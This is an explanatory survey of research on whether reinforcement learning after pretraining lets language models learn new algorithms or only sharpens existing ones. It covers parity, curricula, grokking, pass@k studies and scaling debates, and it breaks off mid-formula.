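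These results cover a simple kind of training that changes only a network's last layer. The hard example also gives the learner no clues, as if it had to guess a password. Many real problems do offer clues, and Foster and colleagues show how much these can help. Suppose the right answer has 30 tokens and the base model picks each correctly with probability ½. The ratio is 2³⁰, or about a billion, for the whole answer, but only 2 for each token. A second algorithm works backwards from the end of the answer, learning how promising each partial answer is, and the computation it needs depends on the ratio for single tokens.

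This algorithm relies on the strong assumption that a weighted sum of the model's features is enough to tell which next token is likely to lead to more reward. A model with such features can already distinguish a promising half-finished proof from a hopeless one, which is a large part of being good at mathematics. The assumption therefore moves much of the difficulty from reinforcement learning to pretraining.

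### Amplifying a method the model already has

Including a few complete solutions in the pretraining data can provide good coverage. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits, which is extremely hard to learn from answers alone. A fraction p of the training examples showed the running parity after each bit, and the others gave only the answer.

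The transformers learned the long chains quickly. They also learned how common each format was, so they wrote a correct long chain with probability p and otherwise guessed. When p is 0.25, the model is right 62.5% of the time, because half of its guesses are correct. But when decoding always picked the most probable token, the model did no better than chance, even after about 10 million training sequences.

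This is because a long chain starts by copying the first bit, and half of all guesses match that bit. After writing the first bit, the model can continue the chain, which has weight p, or stop, which has weight (1 − p)/2. Continuing is more probable only if p is greater than 1/3. The transformers in the experiments began to succeed at about the same threshold.

Reinforcement learning can push p past it. In a simple version, the model generates responses and then trains on the correct ones. All the long chains are correct but only half of the guesses, so the share of long chains rises from p to

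p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

The odds of a long chain double with every round. A share of 1% passes 1/3 after six rounds, and a share of one in a million reaches it after nineteen. But at one in a million, the model has to write about a million responses to produce a single long chain for the first round to amplify. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simple linear model can learn parity this way in a polynomial number of training steps, provided that the long chains are not exponentially rare.

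The proof uses a reward that checks every step of a long chain, which gives the learner more information than an outcome reward. In the transformer experiments, scoring only the last token usually worked too, although one algorithm became unstable when decoding was very random.

Selection should work even faster on tasks where guesses almost never succeed. A random guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in ten billion attempts, so nearly every correct response contains a worked calculation. If 10% of all responses contain one, a single round of keeping only the correct responses would raise that share to almost 100%. Tsilivis and colleagues found that reinforcement learning rapidly improved performance on five-digit multiplication. With seven-digit numbers and worked calculations in only 10% of the data, pretraining did not teach the method in any of the three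 runs, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify.

The training data already contained the parity and multiplication methods. Reinforcement learning selected the approach that worked, and how quickly it did so doesn't show how long it would take to find a method that nobody had written down.

### How easy problems can replace an exponential search

Reinforcement learning can also turn a weak tendency into a reliable method without worked examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a puzzle with two separate trails, each made of n points linked by arrows. The model sees a starting point and all the arrows in scrambled order, and has to name the end of that point's trail. It can write any number of points before it reaches an end, and it gets a reward of 1 if that end is correct.

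A model can solve the puzzle by following the arrows one at a time, or by wandering back and forth along the right trail until it happens to reach the end. Wandering takes far longer but earns the same reward. The untrained model does neither reliably. It is somewhat more likely to step forwards than backwards, and it sometimes jumps to the other trail. After a jump, it is about equally likely to finish at the end of either trail.

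Suppose the model jumps on a tenth of its steps and otherwise moves forwards. From three steps away, it reaches the end without jumping 73% of the time. From 100 steps away, it does so about 0.003% of the time, so its score is almost exactly that of a coin toss. Moving forwards slightly more often would make no measurable difference to that score, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, as with a hidden parity.

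Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two results about this:

- If every training puzzle starts at least some fixed fraction of the trail's length from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a training time that grows exponentially with n.
- If enough of the puzzles start within a few steps of the end, a training time that grows only with n² is enough. The model learns to step forwards almost every time, even from starting points farther away than any in training.

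Training on easy puzzles helps because the model is rewarded for using the same rule that solves the hard ones. Near the end of the trail, stepping forwards instead of backwards noticeably raises the score. The rule is the same everywhere on the trail, so a model that has learned it over three steps can apply it over 100. Training also led the model to take the direct route instead of a wandering one, although the reward is the same for both, because a longer walk gives the model more chances to jump to the wrong trail.

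The same idea works when the steps differ. Suppose that, besides the problem that needs ten choices at probability 0.1 each, there are problems that need only the first choice, others that need the first two, and so on. The model succeeds on the easiest kind about once in ten attempts. Once it makes the first choice reliably, it succeeds about once in ten attempts on the next kind, and the same holds at every level. It therefore needs about 100 samples to succeed once at all ten levels, whereas it would need about ten billion to succeed once on the full problem without the easier ones. Real training takes many successes per level, but even 10,000 times as many samples would be only a million.

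A *curriculum* like this needs easier problems that have checkable answers and require parts of the same method. For a hidden parity, strings with a single 1 would work, but random strings of the same length don't. Mathematicians build their own curricula when they try special cases of a conjecture. Sometimes, though, a model can solve a special case with a trick that doesn't help it solve the general one.

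The proof covers a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. The weights initially treat all the points alike, and some weights stay fixed. Training follows the exact average reward over all possible responses instead of a sample. The initial preference for stepping forwards stands in for what a model learns in pretraining, so the theorem explains how training strengthens such a preference but not where it comes from. The theorem also excludes puzzles of medium difficulty, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think this is only a limitation of their proof, since training worked with such puzzles in their experiments.

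They found a similar effect in a 3-billion-parameter language model they trained to solve systems of equations. Adding easier problems to the training raised its accuracy on the hardest ones from 52.9% to 96.2%. The theory predicts an improvement, though 52.9% is a much milder failure than the standstill the theorem describes. Very easy problems alone were not enough, so in practice the mixture seems to need harder problems too.

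### Deep learning as program synthesis

Pretraining determines how probable each method is when reinforcement learning begins, so which methods reinforcement learning tends to try first depends on what gradient descent tends to learn. A popular hypothesis among researchers who study the insides of networks is that gradient descent tends to learn short programs. On this view, deep learning already performs a practical kind of *program synthesis*, a search for programs that explain the data.

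The ideal version of such a search is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives a program of l bits the weight 2^(−l). Its total prediction error exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most an amount that depends on the length of that predictor's program. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and even the restricted versions that a computer could run take exponential time. The hypothesis is that gradient descent finds similar programs with much less computation.

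The clearest evidence comes from *grokking*, a delayed jump in performance that Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022. In one example, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The model soon memorised the 30% of possible pairs it was trained on but still failed on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly from chance to nearly perfect.

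Nanda and colleagues worked out the new method from the weights. The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds two numbers a and b by adding their angles. It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is largest when c is the correct sum. It does this for several values of k, and the cosines all reach their maximum together only for the correct answer. The training data contained sums and answers but no intermediate steps, so nobody had shown the network this method. That makes it a real counterexample to the idea that someone always has to supply the steps.

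A larger network shows a similar structure. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced how the image classifier InceptionV1 recognises cars. Neurons that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies feed into neurons that respond to whole cars. The network also uses the same edge detectors to recognise many objects, much as a program calls the same subroutine from several places.

Supporters of the hypothesis also point out that a large image classifier can memorise photographs with random labels, yet the same network learns rules that work on new photographs when it is trained on the real labels. A preference for short programs would explain this, because no short program fits random labels. But other preferences for simplicity would explain it too, including the preference for less sensitive functions that Hahn and Rofin found in transformers.

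The evidence for the hypothesis has gaps. Results as clean as the one about modular addition are rare, and researchers can usually explain only a small part of what a large language model does. Supporters reply that researchers may be analyzing the networks at the wrong level. Someone who measured single transistors in a chip running a video game wouldn't see the game's program either. This is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

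It is also unclear what "a program" means for a network. Programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so if one program's weights gradually change into another's, there is no obvious point at which the first program becomes the second. The cause of the preference is also uncertain. In the modular addition example, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) drove the switch from memorising to the general method, but nobody knows how far that explanation extends.

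One critic with a background in program synthesis objected to the name, since the field is about 60 years old and its techniques include brute-force enumeration. The critic found the underlying idea almost obvious, and asked what else networks could be learning if not fairly simple solutions made of parts. The evidence better fits the critic's milder version of the idea, in which networks resemble living things, which are modular in many ways but full of odd dependencies, and find solutions that are simple but not the simplest.

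The hidden parity is a counterexample to the stronger version. Its program is little more than a list of positions, and Solomonoff induction would find it from a few examples, but gradient descent doesn't. RSA decryption with a known key also takes only a short program, and if RSA is secure, no feasible method can learn every such program from examples.

Gradient descent evidently finds some short programs and misses others, so whether scaling has a ceiling depends on which of them superhuman ability requires. Some supporters of the hypothesis are therefore too quick to infer from it that there is no reason in principle to expect a hard ceiling, though they allow that a shortage of data or computation might limit progress.

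### Program length and singular learning theory

Some researchers hope to make the hypothesis precise with *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weights compute the same function. Its central quantity is the *learning coefficient*, λ. As ε shrinks, the share of weight settings whose error is within ε of the best possible shrinks roughly as ε^λ. A low λ therefore means that a relatively large region of settings does nearly as well as the best one.

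A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every weight setting and updates these probabilities as data arrive. If two solutions fit n examples equally well, the one with the lower λ becomes more probable by a factor of roughly n raised to the difference in λ. With a million examples and a difference of 10, the factor is 10⁶⁰.

The proposed link to program length starts with a transformer that repeatedly processes its own output. A few of its layers simulate a universal Turing machine with limited time and memory, and the weights in the other layers store the machine's program. A shorter program uses less of this storage, so more of those weights can take almost any value without affecting the output. If someone picked all the weights at random, the network would therefore be more likely to run a particular short program than a particular long one.

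A preliminary version of the proof uses this to limit the total prediction error of a Bayesian learner that starts with all weight settings equally likely. Leaving out small terms, the limit is proportional to

bits per weight × (weights for the simulator + weights for the program).

The preference for short programs comes from counting weight settings, so nobody has to build it in. But the current construction uses more weights to store each bit of a program as the network gets wider. The result is also only an upper limit, since a network may be able to compute the same function more efficiently than by simulating a Turing machine. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge had earlier related the learning coefficient to program length with a different encoding of Turing machines.

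Even a finished proof would not show what gradient descent does. A Bayesian learner considers every weight setting, including those that run the right program, however far they are from where training begins. Gradient descent starts at one setting, so it can miss a large region of good settings if no downhill path leads there. For example, the Bayesian learner would learn the hidden parity, but gradient descent fails to. Like Levin search, though, the Bayesian learner's guarantee requires far more computation than anyone could carry out.

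Supporters of the hypothesis suggest how gradient descent might manage with less. Programs that share parts may lie close together in the space of weights, with simple programs on the way to more complex ones. Gradient descent could then build a complex program in stages, each of which lowers the error. Easy puzzles similarly let Ran-Milo and colleagues' transformer learn a rule for hard ones. This is still speculation, and it wouldn't help with programs whose parts lower the error only once all of them are in place.

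## What experiments show about reinforcement learning finding new algorithms

Reinforcement learning clearly strengthens methods that a model already uses occasionally. The argument for scaling also needs reinforcement learning to produce new methods, because a model limited to those in its pretraining data is unlikely to find one that nobody knows. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments to test whether reinforcement learning gives language models new methods or only makes them use their existing ones more reliably, an effect they call *sharpening*.

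### Measuring ability with many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt rises whether reinforcement learning teaches a model a new method or makes it use an existing one more often, so most studies use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model solves each problem in a test with probability 2%, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 90% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other half. Pass@1 is now 45%, but pass@256 is only 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it solves nothing that the base model couldn't. If training had added a new method, we would expect the trained model to solve problems on which the base model fails even after hundreds of attempts.

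Researchers usually draw more than k answers to reduce random variation. If c of n answers are correct, the estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 4 correct answers out of 256, pass@64 is about 69%.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when answers are short. In the AIME, an American school competition that many studies use, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries.

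The choice of k also matters. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time still has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so a score of zero doesn't prove that it has no method for solving the problem. But a network gives every token at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts even an untrained network would write any given proof. A claim that a model can't solve a problem therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed.

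Small tests make results noisy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning lowered the pass@64 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 66.7% to 63.3%, and calls the result decisive. But the test had only 30 problems, so the drop was from 20 problems solved to 19.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that even a precise pass@k score does not show which strategies a model uses. That study uses a formal grammar in which a program can check every step and detect when the model has merged several known steps into one.

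### Evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how models did on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

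Guessing doesn't explain these results well. Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 school arithmetic problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

Longer training raised pass@1 further but lowered pass@256, as these results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 new competition problems show:

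| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues' data support the conclusion that training more than doubled pass@1 and left pass@256 about the same or lower. Their own conclusion, that base models consistently do better at large k, is a little too strong, because three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared on these problems slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256, the best with 69.7%.

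*Distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's chains of thought, raised the whole curve. The smaller model can therefore learn new methods from another model, so its size wasn't what limited reinforcement learning.

The training may have been too short. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer in a project called ProRL. They penalized the model for drifting from a reference model, but periodically reset the reference so that the penalty wouldn't permanently keep the model near its starting point. They reported that long training lets a model solve problems its base model can't.

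Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested this claim on ProRL and several larger models. Four of these researchers had also worked on ProRL. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some puzzles, and recorded which problems each model solved at least once:

| Model | Solved before and after training | Only after | Only before |
|---|---|---|---|
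| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some entries in the last two columns must be due to chance, since a model can miss a problem it rarely solves, but chance alone would hardly produce a gap as large as 175 to 48.

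On one graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the base model also solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts, so the gain may not reflect a new skill. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts the base model scored 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, including a different graph-colouring task, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts. ProRL's claim therefore seems to hold for a few kinds of problem, most of them outside mathematics.

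### What the gains consist of

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. All the starting models could already write long chains of thought. Yang divided each change in pass@1 on physics and mathematics problems into three parts:

- *Finishing* is giving an answer before the token limit.
- *Reliability* is being right more often once finished.
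- *Reach* is solving problems that the base model answered wrongly in all eight attempts, minus the base model's wins in the opposite case.

An unfinished answer scores zero, so training teaches a model to fit its reasoning within the token limit. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the base models at 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models averaged 68% on these problems and the base models 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

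When the base models had enough tokens, most of the gain from reinforcement learning was in reliability. For a sample of physics problems, Yang used language models to identify the step that made the trained model's answer right and look for it in the base model's other attempts. All 26 decisive steps were there. For 17 of them, the base model had stated the step in wrong answers without carrying it through.

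Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and the trained model's advantage held up on only five. Of the first 121, the base models solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. The advantage disappeared on another 22 when the models answered again, and 9 were differences in the form of the answer.

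This study supports the sharpening view better than pass@k alone does, because it also compares the steps in the solutions. But distillation had already taught the starting models a great deal, which left less for reinforcement learning to add. Physics was also at most a tiny part of most models' reinforcement learning data. The study is a preprint by one researcher, and its result may not carry over to the leading commercial models, which are much larger than the ones it tested.

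Studies of models' internals give mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that training mainly changes late-layer formatting features, and that adjusting those features directly recovers about 80% of the gain. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features whose link to reasoning was near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and interprets this as training building new abilities. This is only weak evidence for new ability, because a feature can exist in the base model without contributing to reasoning.

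A fall in pass@k can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked each problem through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses in problems that the model usually gets wrong. If a model is right in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time. Training then rarely rewards the right method, and updates from other problems can make the model use that method even less.

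### Solving problems that the base model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, based their main test on Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape through a factory. One kind of machine removes a colour from the front of the tape and directs the robot according to that colour, and another adds a colour to the back. The tape is therefore a queue, as in a *tag system*, a model of computation that removes symbols from the front of a string and adds others to the back. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a new programming language, so no model could have seen programs in it during pretraining. In one family of problems, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

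A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed all 100 test problems in this family, with 128 attempts at each. Since all 12,800 attempts failed, its average success rate on these problems is very probably below one in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because every attempt scored zero.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. The model soon stopped improving, and almost none of its programs passed every test, but it now had a better starting point. When they went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%, similar to the delayed jumps seen in grokking.

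This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do something it couldn't do before in any practical number of attempts. It is less clear how new the algorithm was. Tracking how much of a sequence has appeared so far is a textbook method, which the model may have known from other languages, though it had to learn to express that method with two kinds of machine. The researchers also had to design the partial credit, and on a harder family of problems the same partial credit never led to a complete solution.

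Training on easier problems could replace partial credit, but only if solving them took related methods. Pattern matching and problems on tapes that represented binary numbers were about equally difficult, but only training on pattern matching prepared the model for the target family. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a curriculum can extend what a model solves at large k.

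Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on separate skills, such as rotating containers and gravity, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. It still failed nearly every problem that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats exactly.

### Composing known skills

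Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied composition with invented functions on strings. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, g(f("cat")) is "ttaacc". They first taught the separate functions to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. Its accuracy on combinations of three rose from near zero to about 30%, and on combinations of four to about 15%. Next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect.

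The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations, which suggests that the model had learned something general about combining steps. But reinforcement learning on the separate functions alone didn't teach the model to combine them. Yuan and colleagues argue that the negative pass@k results come from tasks that base models already do well.

Later studies differ on how much help a model needs to begin combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each part needs the previous part's result. After seeing worked examples with two parts, a model improved through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five. Without those examples it didn't improve at all, although it could solve the parts separately. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A likely reason is that Yuan and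 colleagues' model practised on combinations of two, where early success was more likely than on chains of three to five.

Most of the other evidence also favours practising combinations:

- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. Compared with training on single problems, this raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.
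- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, whereas practice on separate skills may not be enough for combining them.
- *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* reports that reinforcement learning can separate out the steps in worked solutions and recombine them in new ways.

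In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. The results may differ from those with the bouncing balls because the tasks differ. Sun and colleagues suggest that a program can combine two simulations by joining their code, while a mathematical problem may need a new idea to connect two skills.

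A model can also learn some combinations more easily than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, 2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle like Zhou's example of making 2025 from given numbers. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and used forms of expression they hadn't practised. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on those that nest to the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

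### Controlling what the model saw in pretraining

Researchers can't be sure what was in a released model's pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by training their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right, so lucky guesses didn't affect pass@k.

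On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, the result depended on the training data. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could still occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, and the gains extended to problems with up to 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues call the 11-to-14 range the *edge of competence*. Problems far beyond it were too hard to be useful for training.

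They also changed the subject of the word problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When simple problems about the new subject made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning didn't help the model transfer its skill to that subject. At 1%, it did, even for the longest problems.

*Mid-training* is further next-token training, after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, on data closer to the target task. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

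Zhang and colleagues use these results to explain the dispute. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies with positive results used artificial tasks that pretraining covers little. This explanation fits most of the evidence, but Zhang and colleagues used a tiny model, and their hardest problems are about twice as long as those in pretraining and use the same operations. Solving them may be closer to length generalization than to finding a new algorithm.

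### Games and program search

AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can discover strategies that people hadn't taught it. The program started with random play and became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. Even early in training it had successes to learn from, because every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play. It played against copies of itself, so its opponent improved as it did, and nobody had to design a curriculum.

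AlphaZero also searched through many possible continuations before each move. This search usually found a better move than the network's first choice, and the network then learned to imitate the better move. A language model in the usual training loop instead learns only from the chains it writes.

Yue and colleagues give two further reasons for the difference. First, a Go player has at most a few hundred possible moves on each turn, while a language model may choose among 100,000 tokens, so two tokens allow 10 billion combinations. Second, without pretraining a language model would almost never write a correct solution, but pretraining also keeps the model's attempts close to what it has already learned.

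AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for programs without retraining the language model. The model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version. The system keeps the promising versions for the model to change further. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. A language model can therefore help find a new algorithm even if reinforcement learning adds no new methods to its weights.

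Both systems could score their attempts exactly and make a great many of them cheaply. They also had a way to progress in stages, which many reasoning tasks lack:

| Task | Exact score | Cheap attempts | Way to progress in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, with AlphaZero | the rules of the game | simulated games | self-play |
| Finding programs, with AlphaEvolve | automatic tests | running a program | each improved version becomes a starting point |
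| Competition mathematics | the known answer | sampled chains of thought | easier problems, if someone has collected them |
| Choosing a research agenda | none | no, results can take years | no obvious one |

Self-play is hard to extend to the last two rows. A model could set itself problems, but it would also need a reliable way to check the answers.

### Where the studies agree

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on two things about the base model: whether it can produce complete solutions in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out the separate steps. This gives three cases, which match most of the experiments:

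- If the model sometimes solves the whole problem, reinforcement learning makes it more reliable but hardly extends what it can solve with many attempts.
- If it can do the steps but not combine them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination. The training problems must require combining steps, and the model needs some early reward, from easier problems, partial credit or a few worked examples.
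- If it can't do the steps, reinforcement learning on final answers has nothing to build on, and the model has to acquire them in another way, such as further pretraining or distillation.

Qu tested the framework only on artificial tasks with three small models, but the second case is the one that matters for the argument about scaling. Every algorithm, including those nobody has found yet, is a combination of simple steps, so knowing the steps doesn't by itself limit what a model could learn. In the controlled experiments, the successful combinations were short programs, chains of a few functions, and calculations of up to 20 operations. An unknown algorithm might need a much longer combination.

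## Whether more scale is enough for superhuman ability

"Scaling is sufficient" can mean that superhuman ability would appear at some finite scale, at a scale people can afford, or with today's methods unchanged. People who seem to disagree about scaling are sometimes discussing different claims.

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic estimates that training a model to write a good scientific paper would take about 10³⁵ arithmetic operations and 100,000 times more data than developers seem to have. The believer replies that if the only obstacle is the size of the internet, then a method that fits in a few hundred lines of code would have produced a human-level mind given enough data. Both could be right, because a finite scale could be enough and still require more computation and data than developers can obtain.

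Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce artificial general intelligence by 2040. The forecast is optimistic, but it doesn't support the third reading because it depends on better algorithms.

### Some finite scale

The first reading is almost trivially true for tasks with a reliable checker, because even an untrained network would eventually write any given proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would need about 10^5000 attempts to write a particular proof of 1,000 tokens. The argument fails for tasks without a checker, such as choosing a research agenda, because there would be no way to know when to stop searching.

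The first reading can also be false if scaling means only training the same model for longer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that when a given model is trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems, its score approaches a ceiling well below perfect. If a task requires a score above that ceiling, no amount of further training of this kind will be enough. The first reading is therefore defensible only if scaling also includes larger models, more data or longer chains of thought.

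### The cost of emulating an algorithm

A Turing-complete system can imitate any algorithm, but the imitation may be much slower than the original. In AlphaZero, for example, DeepMind's engineers wrote the search through possible moves as a separate program, so the network didn't have to discover it. A general-purpose network could in principle emulate the same search. Its chip would use parallel matrix multiplications to imitate a machine that takes one step at a time, and that machine would imitate a search the chip could have run in parallel from the start.

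In 2020, one researcher made a rough guess that the slowdown for a recurrent network was perhaps a factor of a million, but he has since warned readers not to assume he still agrees. The constructions for transformers lead to similar figures. Even the direct simulation of an ordinary computer would take at least five million times as long as a laptop to sort a million items.

Training would also have to find weights that carry out the search. Half of a tree search may be no more useful than none, in which case gradient descent has no gradient toward the full search. The same problem arises when a network must learn the parity of a hidden subset of its input bits, because finding only some of those bits doesn't improve its predictions.

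As with the Tower of Hanoi, a model can avoid much of this work by writing a program and having an ordinary computer run it. The model would still have to do the steps that need judgement, such as deciding whether a partial proof looks promising.

General methods that make use of more computation have tended to beat methods built on human expertise, which the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the *bitter lesson*. Believers in scaling often cite it, but it doesn't imply that every general method will solve every problem with enough computation. A plain network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer is also a general method, and researchers still needed transformers to get today's language models.

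Part of the 2020 objection was that a fixed number of layers limits how long a transformer can compute before answering. That part is out of date now that models write chains of thought.

A model can use a new idea while the explanation is in its context window, but it needs many examples to absorb the idea into its weights. Patel's sceptic contrasts this with telling a child that the sun is at the centre of the solar system, which immediately changes how the child makes sense of the night sky. Longer chains of thought don't remove this difference, though notes stored outside the context window might make it matter less.

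### Missing parts and the example of evolution

Even an efficient learner might never develop some of the abilities that make up human intelligence. speck1447 worried that cognition has several unrelated parts and that scaling one architecture may not produce them all.

A fuller version of the reply from evolution is that researchers design training processes rather than minds. On this view, a training process should be compared with natural selection, which has far fewer distinct functions than the minds it produced.

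Patel's believer also cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who showed that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. Scale may therefore explain much of the difference between people and other primates. But rodents with relatively large brains have far fewer neurons than expected from their brain mass, so some designs scale much better than others. We can't infer from this comparison whether transformers scale more like primate brains or rodent brains.

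Evolution is good evidence that a simple process can produce general intelligence at some finite scale. It is weaker evidence for the other readings of the claim that scale is enough. Evolution kept changing the design of brains, so it didn't scale up one fixed method, and it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. Gradient descent on text may need far less computation than evolution did, or it may miss abilities that evolution produced because survival depended on them.

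People who make this reply generally accept that the missing parts have to appear at a scale developers can reach. One of them expected the power used by training systems to grow from about 20 megawatts for GPT-4 to about 5 gigawatts sometime between 2028 and 2030, even if the results were poor, in which case progress would slow in the 2030s. On this view, a model doesn't need every part of cognition from the start, because it might fill the gaps by training itself, but it would first need to be good enough at AI research.

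### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that no feasible learning method can produce a human-like mind. If so, the second reading would be false for any system that learns by imitating people. Their proof imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. It has four steps:

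1. Human cognition is a form of computation, so some program produces human behaviour.
2. Dr. Ingenia can keep drawing perfect examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.
3. She succeeds if she finds a program, within some limit on length, that chooses human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance.
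4. A method that could do this would also solve a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*, which is intractable.

The standard in the third step is very low. If A is the program, it has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

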